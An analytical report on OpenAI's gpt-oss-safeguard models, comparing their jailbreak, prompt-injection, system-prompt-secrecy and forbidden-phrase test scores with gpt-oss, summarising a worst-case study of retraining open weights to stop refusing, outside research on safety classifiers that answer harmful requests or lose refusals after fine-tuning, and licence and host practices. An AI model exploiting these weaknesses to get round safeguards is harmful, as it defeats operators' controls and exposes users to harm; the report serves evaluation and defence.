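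Scoring lower than gpt-oss does not make the safety models unusually unsafe. OpenAI's August 2025 model card for gpt-oss gives scores on the same benchmark for o4-mini and GPT-4o, two models it had offered to the public. The larger safety model scores higher than o4-mini in eight of the eleven categories. The smaller one scores higher than GPT-4o in seven, including the illicit and violent category, where GPT-4o scored 0.633.

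OpenAI also tested how well the models refuse when a request includes a known jailbreak. The larger safety model matched or slightly beat gpt-oss-120b in all four categories, with scores from 0.982 to 0.993. The smaller one did worse than gpt-oss-20b in all four. The largest gap was on non-violent crime, where it scored 0.916 and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.960, so its share of unsafe replies was more than twice as high.

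### Conflicting instructions

In the instruction hierarchy tests, a user's message conflicts with a system or developer message that outranks it. In some tests, the model must keep a password or its whole system prompt secret. In others, it must not write a phrase such as "access granted" when the user tries to make it do so. The score is the share of attempts in which the model obeys the higher-ranking message.

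| Test, and which message the user opposes | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the system prompt secret (system) | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |
| Resisting prompt injection (system) | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Phrase protection (system) | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Password protection (system) | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
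| Phrase protection (developer) | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Password protection (developer) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |

OpenAI mislabelled the last column of its table of phrase and password results as "gpt-oss-safeguard-120b", which is also the heading of the second column. The last column's scores almost certainly belong to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, because they differ from those in the second column and directly follow gpt-oss-20b's, as the smaller safety model's scores do in all the other tables of chat results.

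On that reading, the smaller safety model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, did worse than gpt-oss-20b on all six tests. Its largest loss was on phrase protection under a developer's instruction. In 1,000 attempts, gpt-oss-20b would write the forbidden phrase 339 times and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b 561 times. An airline might tell its booking assistant never to write "refund approved". If these rates held for that phrase, a customer who tried to get the smaller safety model to write it would succeed more than half the time.

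The larger safety model was far better than gpt-oss-120b at keeping its system prompt secret, but it scored 10 to 12 points lower on phrase protection.

OpenAI writes that it needs more research to understand why the safety models tend to do worse on these tests. One possibility is that a model trained to judge texts and explain its labels also tends to quote the text it is given. A user who wants the model to write "access granted" will probably include those words in the message. Quoting the message would then fail the phrase test but could not reveal the password, which the user doesn't know. This would explain why the phrase scores fell so much more than the password scores, but OpenAI publishes no transcripts to check this against.

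These results may also matter for filtering, because a filter has to follow its policy over any instructions in the text it classifies. OpenAI reports no test of whether such instructions can change the label. If the smaller safety model's weakness extends to labeling, it is a problem for the model's intended use as well as for chat.

### Facts, bias and languages

OpenAI tested the models' factual knowledge with SimpleQA, which has about 4,000 questions with short answers, and PersonQA, which has questions about people. The models could not search the web. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly. The model presumably gives no answer to the rest.

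On SimpleQA, the larger safety model answered 14.2% of questions correctly and 82.2% incorrectly, compared with 16.8% and 78.2% for gpt-oss-120b. The smaller one answered 7.2% correctly, compared with 6.7% for gpt-oss-20b. On PersonQA, both safety models gave wrong answers 2 to 3 percentage points more often than their counterparts. These differences should hardly affect a developer's choice, since none of the four models is fit to answer such questions from memory.

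Both safety models scored higher than the original models on BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions are ambiguous. For example, a text might mention a young man and an old man, and the question might ask which of them struggled with an app. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. Other questions supply the missing information. On the ambiguous questions, accuracy rose from 0.87 to 0.93 for the larger model and from 0.79 to 0.91 for the smaller one. On the others, it rose from 0.90 to 0.95 for the larger model and from 0.89 to 0.93 for the smaller one. This may be because BBQ requires working out what a text does and does not establish, which is close to what OpenAI trained the safety models to do.

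The last test, MMMLU, consists of exam questions that professionals translated into 14 languages. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.1 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 72.2 |
| Medium | 79.3 | 79.9 | 73.5 | 75.6 |
| High | 81.3 | 80.9 | 75.7 | 76.8 |

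OpenAI calls this parity. That is fair at high effort, but at low effort the safety models gained 4.0 and 5.2 points, and in Swahili the smaller one rose from 46.2 to 55.5. They may have gained because they write more reasoning on the low setting. OpenAI's gpt-oss card shows that longer reasoning generally makes answers more accurate and slower. OpenAI doesn't give the length of the reasoning, so it is unclear whether the safety models are also slower.

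### Does the worst-case study carry over?

All these tests cover the models as OpenAI released them. People who have the weights can retrain the models for harmful purposes, and for that risk OpenAI relies on an earlier study of gpt-oss.

In August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI examined how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss-120b (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers trained private copies of the model to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared these copies with o3, an OpenAI model available only as a hosted service, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen3).

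OpenAI measured danger against the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one and worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the retraining made little difference, and none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

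Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models. They didn't retrain the rival open models, so the comparison probably overstates the danger of gpt-oss relative to them. They also caution that they may have missed some of its capability because their data was limited and their tools were simple. The abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes the net new harm from the release as limited.

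OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR remained dissatisfied on one important point, because OpenAI told it that the biology category had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High but did not reveal them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close the retrained model came to those thresholds. METR did the review under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval.

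OpenAI says the result also applies to gpt-oss-safeguard because it added no biology or cybersecurity data. It does not report trying to retrain the safety models themselves.

A better argument supports the same conclusion. gpt-oss was already public when OpenAI released the safety models, so an attacker with a given budget could choose whichever model let them reach the greater harmful capability. Releasing a safety model therefore makes the worst case worse only if the attacker can reach a greater harmful capability from it than from gpt-oss.

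That could happen even without biology or cybersecurity data, because, as Wallace and colleagues point out, harmless training, for example in general science, can produce dangerous capabilities as a by-product. In their cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss often failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Further training that fixed these problems would help an attacker, but training in policy labelling seems unlikely to fix them. The exam scores are also somewhat reassuring, because the larger safety model did no better than gpt-oss-120b at high effort, the setting Wallace and colleagues used.

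The claim about the data is harder to check because a policy on weapons or malware would normally come with examples. OpenAI doesn't say whether it left those subjects out of the training or didn't count the examples as biology or cybersecurity data. METR also notes that the study did not cover a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then releases the new weights for others to build on. This limitation applies equally to gpt-oss.

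OpenAI's inference is probably right but untested. If it is right, someone planning serious harm gains nothing by starting from the safety model, and advice to use gpt-oss for chat does nothing to prevent such harm.

### How far the scores support the advice

Wallace and colleagues published 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI gave none for the safety models, and SimpleQA is the only test for which it stated the number of questions. A reader can still work out how many prompts a test would need for a gap to stand out from chance. If two models score p₁ and p₂ on n prompts each, the gap exceeds the usual 95% margin of error when

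n > 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Comparison | Scores | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and safeguard-20b, phrase protection (developer) | 0.661 and 0.439 | about 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b and safeguard-120b, self-harm intent | 0.950 and 0.864 | about 90 |
| gpt-oss-120b and safeguard-120b, multi-policy accuracy | 32.5% and 46.3% | about 95 |
| gpt-oss-20b and safeguard-20b, illicit and violent | 0.744 and 0.657 | about 210 |
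| gpt-5-thinking and safeguard-120b, multi-policy accuracy | 43.2% and 46.3% | about 2,000 |

The loss on phrase protection would be convincing even on a small test, but the narrow win over gpt-5-thinking may be noise. The formula treats the scores as independent samples. The models probably answered the same prompts, so OpenAI could use fewer prompts if it compared the models' answers to each one. But the largest losses in a long list tend to include some that chance has exaggerated.

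Besides sampling error, differences in testing could affect the comparison. The gpt-oss scores in the October report match those in the August card except for a difference of 0.1 in one exam score, so OpenAI apparently reused the old results and ran new tests only on the safety models. If it changed the grading model or the test settings in between, some of the gap would come from that change. Grading errors can also affect a comparison. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude models against its own, it found them level with o3 in one jailbreak scenario only after allowing for the automatic grader's mistakes.

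OpenAI has an interest in presenting its releases as safe, but it published many results that make the safety models look worse than gpt-oss, so selective reporting is less of a concern than the tests it didn't run. In the August card, OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b at high effort solved 62.4% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, completed 67.8% of the customer service tasks in Tau-Bench Retail, and scored 57.6% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. It reports none of these scores for the safety models. They would have been the most direct test of its claim that gpt-oss is better for other applications, since people want chatbots and agents to write, code and use tools.

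A developer who needs only a chatbot still has a reason to choose gpt-oss, which costs no more and is somewhat safer by most of the published scores. The case is stronger for the smaller model, because gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did worse than gpt-oss-20b on every jailbreak and instruction hierarchy test.

The choice is less clear for a company that can run only one large model for both jobs. Compared with gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, gpt-oss-120b scores 13.8 points lower on multi-policy accuracy, but about 3 points higher on average on the harder disallowed requests and 10 to 12 points higher on phrase protection. It is also better at coding and tool use, by an unknown amount. These scores measure different things, so the company has to decide which errors would hurt it more. If it filters thousands of public posts a day and only its own staff use the chatbot, it could reasonably choose the safety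 model for both jobs, against OpenAI's advice.

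## Independent experiments on safety models outside their intended task

Independent researchers have mostly studied how well safety models label text when the content, the policy or the prompt differs from what the models were trained on. Several models did badly, even on tasks that many people would call safety work.

### Unfamiliar content, policies and formats

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten safety models on 1,445 English prompts. About 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that some models had been trained on the public prompts but cannot prove it.

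All ten models did worse on the new prompts, but only 10 of those 145 prompts were harmless, compared with more than a third of the public ones. A model that lets almost everything through would therefore score much lower on the new set. Llama Guard 3 8B passed 97.3% of all harmless prompts and caught 21.8% of harmful ones. At those rates it would score 27% on the new set, close to its actual 24.8%, so the different mix of prompts explains nearly all of its 26-point drop. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives 83%, but it scored 33.8%, which indicates a real weakness on the new prompts.

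*SafePro* (2026) tested safety models on another kind of unfamiliar content, instructions for AI agents that do professional work. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which has a built-in policy, had a detection accuracy of 10.9%, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reached 50.5% with a policy written for the test. Being able to read a policy probably helped, but it also makes scores harder to compare. As *AprielGuard* (2025) points out, OpenAI supplies no default policy, so each research team writes its own, and a low score may partly reflect a poor policy.

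Changing the policy can make a safety model almost useless. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested five models on up to 200 cases from each of 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. Llama Guard 3 8B judged 51% of the cases correctly, while the four general models judged 90% to 92% correctly. Llama Guard answered "compliant" about 98.5% of the time, which is enough to explain its score because roughly half the cases were compliant. The researchers had to adapt its prompt because the standard template has no field for an arbitrary rule, so a better prompt might have helped.

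*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports a similar failure on a test of whether an agent's recorded actions complied with a policy. Llama Guard 4 had an accuracy of 42.4% and an F1 score of 59.5%. A model that gave every case the same label would get these scores. If that label is correct for a share p of the cases, accuracy is p and F1 is 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.595 when p is 0.424. Llama Guard 3 had almost the same scores. Llama Guard 2 apparently gave nearly every case the opposite label. A small model that the researchers trained for this task did well, so the problem is specialisation in a different task rather than specialisation itself.

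Prompt format affects accuracy much more in some models than in others. When Young tested seven prompt templates on five models, accuracy varied by 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard-8B and by 20.7 points for Google's ShieldGemma-2B.

Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested how much the format of a policy matters. They used gpt-oss-safeguard-20b to stop programmers from sending passwords or confidential data to coding assistants. Two of them work at OpenAI, so the study is not independent. With a policy in prose, the model stopped 96.5% of the sensitive prompts or sent them for review, and wrongly blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones. With the same policy in JSON, a structured data format, the figures were 92.7% and 1.3%. With a one-line instruction and no policy, it caught only 60.1% of the sensitive prompts. The policy's content therefore mattered far more than its format.

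The effect of language is less clear. Young used only English. About a third of the prompts that Park and colleagues wrote were in Korean, but their main results combine all the languages.

### Answering instead of labelling

Young also found that two generative safety models sometimes answered a harmful request instead of labelling it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. These rates are approximate because software identified the answers and Young checked only a sample by hand.

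How much this matters depends on what the operator's software does with a reply that contains no label. Park and colleagues designed their software to block the prompt if it found no recognised decision. An unwanted answer then causes a false alarm at worst, and no user sees the answer. An operator who showed users the safety model's text would have a much bigger problem.

The finding supports the view that some safety models keep part of the chat behaviour of the models they came from. It doesn't show how good they would be as chatbots, and Young did not test gpt-oss-safeguard. The outside studies that included it used it as a classifier, and there seems to be no published outside test of it as a chatbot.

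### Fine-tuning for another task

A company might train a safety model further on its own documents or customer conversations. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such training in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They fine-tuned three safety models on 2,000 harmless examples of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave each model 20 harmful prompts. The table shows how many replies contained refusal keywords.

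| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that safety models are especially fragile because their representation of harm is concentrated in a few internal features. The evidence for this is weak. With only 20 prompts, each reply shifts the results by five percentage points. Refusal keywords are also a poor measure for models built to output labels. Before fine-tuning, 90% of Llama Guard 3's replies counted as neither refusing nor complying, probably because a correct "unsafe" contains no refusal keyword. Granite Guardian's collapse is sharper, but several measurements of its internal states were exactly zero afterwards, which may mean the model broke down numerically rather than lost its ability to recognize harm.

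A larger test of WildGuard used harmful prompts from four public datasets. The share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after the fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the training with a penalty for disturbing the internal features that separate harmful from harmless prompts, the share was 3.6%. So the damage may be avoidable, at least in WildGuard.

General models have the same problem. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on school maths problems, though less than after training on harmful material. Hossain and colleagues argue that safety models lose more safety than general models do, but they compare their results with an earlier study of different models under different conditions.

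They do not report how accurately each model labels a large set of harmful and harmless texts, in its normal format, before and after fine-tuning, which would be the most useful measurement for an operator. Until someone measures this, a company that fine-tunes a safety model for any purpose would be wise to retest its labels before relying on them.

### Safety models as graders and teachers

Researchers also use safety models to grade other models, so the grader's errors affect the result. In the larger test, Hossain and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 8B judge WildGuard's replies. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items from six public datasets. If it missed the same share of WildGuard's harmful replies and raised no false alarms, the true attack success rates would be about 14% before fine-tuning and 26% after. The relative increase would be the same,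 but both rates would be much higher than reported.

None of these studies tests a safety model as a reward signal, scoring a chatbot's replies during training, or as a filter for training data. In both roles, the safety model's mistakes would affect the model being trained, which is also the main risk of using a safety model as a teacher.

The August 2026 study by da Cruz Filho and colleagues is a detailed example of distillation, in which a larger "teacher" model is used to train smaller "students". They wanted a filter that could run on an ordinary processor, without the graphics processor that most safety models need. Their hardware limited them to teachers of at most 8 billion parameters, and after comparing candidates they chose Llama Guard 3 8B. It took 7.9 hours to label all the prompts.

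They split the training prompts by licence, with 75,112 from datasets that allow commercial use in one group and 22,332 from datasets with non-commercial or copyleft terms in another. A model meant for deployment could be trained only on the first group, while a research version could use both. If the same prompt appeared in both groups, they kept the commercial copy. They kept a third group out of training for evaluation, and its labels did not come from the teacher, Llama Guard 3, so that the test would not reward student models for copying the teacher's mistakes.

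They also corrected two kinds of error in the teacher's labels. The teacher often failed to flag personal information, so they added that label to 1,711 prompts from a dataset of such information. It also marked some prompts from two collections of harmful requests as safe. They relabelled about 150 of these using other evidence and dropped 90.

They then trained six students and tested them on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts. The table compares two of them with the teacher.

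| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts blocked | False alarms | Median time on a desktop processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | Not measured |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms, in a compressed version |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 24 ms |

DistilBERT blocked more harmful prompts than its teacher but raised twice as many false alarms. The Qwen student blocked 23 harmless prompts instead of 29, a difference that could easily be chance. Even so, both students kept most of the teacher's ability to separate harmful from harmless prompts at a small fraction of its size.

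The students also shared many of the teacher's weaknesses. They all let through roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts and were very poor at recognising harmful advice. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame their own definition of harmful advice for the second problem, since models of very different sizes failed in the same way.

Leaving out the non-commercial data seems to have done little harm to performance. When the researchers added it to the training data for one of the smallest student models, average F1 across the categories rose by only 0.005, and false alarms rose from 16.7% to 19.3%. They ran each version only once, so these small differences may be noise. The grouping covers only the licences of the prompts, so a company that wants to sell such a filter would still have to check Meta's terms for Llama Guard 3, which produced the labels.

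Meta built Llama Guard 3 to label prompts, so using it to label training data is a mild departure from its intended use. Errors can spread further in this use, however, because every student model trained on the data can learn a repeated error, whereas a wrong label in a filter affects one message.

### When a general model classifies as well

The advice to use safety models for safety work assumes they do it better than general models. Results for two pairs of related models in Hu's study show that whether this is true depends on which errors matter most.

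Hu asked the general version of Llama 3.1 8B to flag unsafe content, and it flagged 85% of the harmless items, which would make it unusable as a filter. Llama Guard 3 8B, which Meta made from Llama 3.1 8B, flagged less than 33% of them. Google's ShieldGemma 9B missed 50.2% of harmful items, while Gemma-2-9B, a general model from the same family, missed only 7.5% and flagged 27.2% of harmless ones. ShieldGemma's policy covers just four types of harm, so many of its misses were harms it wasn't meant to detect.

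Hu reports that all four safety models in the study raised fewer false alarms than the general models' average of 32.9%. But Llama 3.1 8B raises that average, and the other five general models average about 22%. Hu also gave the general models only a short instruction, with no detailed policy.

Sadhu and colleagues supplied the relevant rule, and the general models they tested, including Llama 3.1 8B, easily beat Llama Guard 3. But when the researchers deleted the rule, each general model's accuracy changed by no more than four points, and fewer than 200 of up to 4,000 cases per model went from right to wrong. The general models could usually recognise a violation from the case alone, so their high scores are poor evidence that they can follow an unfamiliar policy.

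*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies. A model had to name every rule a conversation broke. The first level had independent rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrote the policies with invented concepts so that prior knowledge would not help. The table shows how often GPT-5.5, a general model from OpenAI, and the larger of OpenAI's safety models found exactly the right set of rules.

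| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

When given the whole policy, all ten general models in the study did better on average than either size of gpt-oss-safeguard. The safety model's performance collapsed at the second level partly because of the policy's length. The exceptions and conditions alone added about 1,200 tokens, twice the top of the range that ROOST and OpenAI recommend for an entire policy. When the researchers presented one rule at a time, with the parts of the policy that affected it, the safety model's performance came much closer to GPT-5.5's. An operator could do the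 same, but would need someone to organise the policy and would have to run the model once per rule, about 29 times per conversation at the second level.

GPT-5.5 also refused to process 7.9% of the cases, compared with 0.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, and the researchers excluded refusals from the scores. The operator gets no label when a model refuses, so GPT-5.5's lead would be somewhat smaller in practice.

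Park and colleagues gave the same data-protection policy to four models and tested them on 927 prompts. The safety model did better than the smaller general models.

| Model | Sensitive prompts stopped or sent for review | Harmless prompts wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% |

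gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was the main classifier in that project, and the researchers had revised the policy after studying errors on a separate set of prompts. If those errors came from gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, as seems likely, the wording may suit it better than the others.

A general model can also classify well with added components. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system that runs gpt-oss-20b over two rounds and averaged 87% accuracy on eight public tests, about ten points above Llama Guard 4. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes a classifier that uses a general model's internal states instead of its written answer. This classifier matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B, and on one set of harmful prompts it detected 75%, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard.

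gpt-oss-safeguard looks like a reasonable choice for a short policy and a limited budget. For a long policy with many exceptions, a leading general model is probably better, unless the operator can split the policy into separate rules. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Park and colleagues tested the original gpt-oss, and the *CourtGuard* result for gpt-oss-20b measures the whole system rather than the model alone. OpenAI's own comparison is therefore still the best evidence that the fine-tuning improved labelling.

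## What happens to usage terms after the weights are released

A developer who publishes weights usually can't see how people use them, but some uses show up in public code. Programmers often share their code on GitHub, and the code names any model it loads from Hugging Face. Several research teams have used this code to check whether applications built on a model carry over its licence terms. The code is much weaker evidence of whether the people behind those applications obey the terms.

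### From model to application

Jewitt, Li and colleagues followed licences from training data to finished software in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025). They collected metadata for about 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets up to April 2025, then selected 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. They searched GitHub for Python files that named one of these models and checked that the code loaded it, since a name can also appear in a comment. They found about 136,000 projects, which together used 6,999 of the models.

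The researchers then sorted the licences into categories, including "ML licences", which are written for machine-learning models and often forbid certain uses. When a project used a model with an ML licence, the project itself had an ML licence only 0.4% of the time. Most of the projects had permissive licences. By the researchers' rules, 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a project were licence conflicts, and in 85% of those conflicts the model had an ML licence and the project had a permissive one.

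The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on which compatibility rules are used. When the researchers applied the European Commission's compatibility table to the same links, the rate was 3.2%, and with a table from an earlier academic study it was 1.1%. They attribute the gap to older tables not covering the terms in ML licences. Their own counts support this, since their rate would be about 5% without the conflicts that start from an ML licence.

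A conflict in this sense is also not the same as a breach. Suppose a student writes a program that uses Llama to summarise lecture notes and publishes the code under the MIT licence. The MIT licence covers the student's code. The project doesn't include the weights, so anyone who runs the program has to get them from Hugging Face, where Meta asks users to agree to its terms. The researchers would count this as a conflict, although the student has not relicensed Llama and Meta doesn't forbid summarising notes. Jewitt and colleagues point out that ML licences commonly require an application to include the original terms. That requirement matters most for projects that distribute the model, and the study doesn't distinguish these from projects that only name it.

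*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, traced 232,270 chains, each linking a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. ML licences carried over from model to application 4.2% of the time. For example, StarCoder, a model for writing code, has a licence that forbids some uses. Of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence of their own, 314 had no ML licence.

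The 4.2% is about ten times the earlier figure, but the samples differ. The second study could include only models whose developers declare their training data (7.1% of the models on Hugging Face), and Jewitt and colleagues don't know whether those developers are more or less careful than others. Either way, very few applications have the same kind of licence as the model.

Copyleft licences, which require people who build on a work to release the result under the same terms, survived the same step much more often, at 39.0%. The researchers suggest this is because programmers know these licences from ordinary software and have had tools for checking them for decades. This is plausible, though some of the matches will be coincidences, since a programmer may have chosen a copyleft licence before picking a model.

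Even the light conditions in permissive licences often go unmet. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 95.8% of 4,077 models labelled as MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD came without the full licence text. Of the applications using models that did include the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice.

These studies can't detect whether people follow OpenAI's advice about gpt-oss-safeguard, because the advice is not in the licence. If a company ignored the advice by building a public chatbot on the model, but released its code under Apache 2.0, the researchers would record the licence as preserved. If programmers rarely keep even the notice that the licence requires, there is little reason to expect them to pass on an optional recommendation.

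### From model to derivative

Anyone who publishes a derivative model passes on the developer's weights in altered form. Licences survive this step far more often than when someone only names the model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 pairs of a parent model and its derivative, or about 48,000 pairs.

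The 85% that kept their licence probably make restrictive terms look more durable than they are, because more than 60% of the licences on Hugging Face are permissive and developers have little reason to change those. Most changes were from company licences, such as those for Gemma and Llama, to permissive or copyleft ones. Developers most often replaced Gemma's licence with Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though Google requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of its agreement. A person who downloads such a derivative may never learn that Google forbids certain uses.

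Usage guidance is more easily lost than licence terms at this step because developers put it in the model card, and derivatives tend to have shorter cards. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card was about twice as long as its derivative's on average. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Hugging Face's training software fills in a template with a heading for intended uses, but writes under it only that more information is needed. The researchers measured length and didn't check which passages disappeared, so their figures don't show how often advice on use gets lost. But the advice for gpt-oss-safeguard is only two sentences long, and someone who fine-tunes the model would have to copy them into the new card deliberately.

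### How hosts present gpt-oss-safeguard

Many people never see OpenAI's model card, because they get the model through other companies. These companies write their own pages, which repeat the card's advice to varying degrees.

Microsoft's Foundry model catalogue page for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b repeats OpenAI's recommendation in full. Further down, under the headings for key use cases and out-of-scope use cases, Microsoft states that the provider has not supplied the information. It also lists the model's type as "Chat completion". A developer who skims only these fields could miss the recommendation and conclude that OpenAI gave no guidance on suitable uses.

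LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models locally, also repeats the recommendation. It then describes the larger model as designed for "production, general purpose, high reasoning use cases". That phrase probably comes from the description of gpt-oss-120b, the general model from which the larger safety model was made.

Ollama, whose software does a similar job, omits from its model page both the sentence about intended use and the advice to choose gpt-oss for other work. It keeps the warning that the raw chain of thought is not for general users. Near the top, the page offers one-line commands that start Claude Code, Codex and other agents with gpt-oss-safeguard, although OpenAI recommends gpt-oss for agents. Ollama probably adds these commands to every model that can call software tools. Its launch post, *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), introduces the models as tools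 for safety classification but also omits the advice about other work.

OpenRouter forwards requests for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b to two companies that run the model, Amazon Bedrock and Groq. Its page for the model, *OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, describes it as suited to safety tasks such as content classification and links to the user guide, but doesn't advise against other uses.

| Where people find the model | Presents it as a safety model | Recommends gpt-oss for other work | What might suggest wider use |
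|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, OpenAI's page (August 2026) | Yes | Yes | Sample code with ordinary questions and no policy |
| Microsoft Foundry (September 2026) | Yes | Yes | Type listed as chat completion, out-of-scope uses left blank |
| LM Studio (September 2026) | Yes | Yes | Larger model called "general purpose" |
| Ollama (April 2026) | Yes | No | Commands for starting coding agents |
| OpenRouter | Yes | No | Support for software tools |

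OpenAI's own pages are not fully consistent either. Besides the question about the capital of France, the sample code on OpenAI's Hugging Face page includes "Who are you?", a question a person might use to open a conversation. The cause is probably the "text-generation" metadata tag on OpenAI's card for the smaller model, *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. Hugging Face appears to supply the same chat code for every conversational model with that tag. The tag is accurate, since the model writes its labels as text. Hugging Face also has a tag for classifiers, but its standard code expects a model that returns scores and would not work here.

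The user guide by ROOST and OpenAI gives a command that opens a chat with the smaller model, and calls this the simplest way to interact with it on a server. The guide then shows a request in the recommended form, with a policy in the system message. OpenAI's Hugging Face profile also links to a demonstration that takes a policy and a prompt, so someone who starts there will see the model used as intended.

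None of these hosts has broken a rule, because Apache 2.0 doesn't require anyone to repeat the advice. Few developers are likely to choose gpt-oss-safeguard for a chatbot because of a stray line of sample code. It's more likely that people who find the model through Ollama or OpenRouter never learn that OpenAI recommends a different one for chat.

### What downloads and traffic reveal

The safety models have a much smaller audience than gpt-oss, judging by download counts. In April 2026, OpenAI's Hugging Face profile listed about 93,000 downloads over the past month for the two safety models together and 11.7 million for the two gpt-oss models, a ratio of about 1 to 125. The figures for LM Studio and Ollama appear to be running totals rather than monthly counts.

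| Model and source | Downloads | Date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, Hugging Face | 50,400 in a month | 14 April 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, Hugging Face | 5,595 in a month | 24 August 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, Hugging Face | 42,900 in a month | 14 April 2026 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Hugging Face | 4.34 million in a month | 14 April 2026 |
| gpt-oss-20b, Hugging Face | 7.35 million in a month | 14 April 2026 |
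| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, LM Studio | 4,600 in total | 20 January 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, LM Studio | 8,300 in total | 7 September 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, LM Studio | 8,200 in total | 30 August 2026 |
| Both sizes, Ollama | 132,000 in total | 15 April 2026 |

The larger safety model's monthly downloads on Hugging Face fell by 89% between April and August. This doesn't show that use fell by as much, because downloads don't measure how often the model is run. A company that downloads the weights once and then checks a million posts a day adds one to the count, while a test server that fetches a fresh copy every night adds about thirty a month, even if it never checks a post. About 1,500 such servers would have to stop to account for the whole drop, or far fewer if each fetched a copy many times a day.

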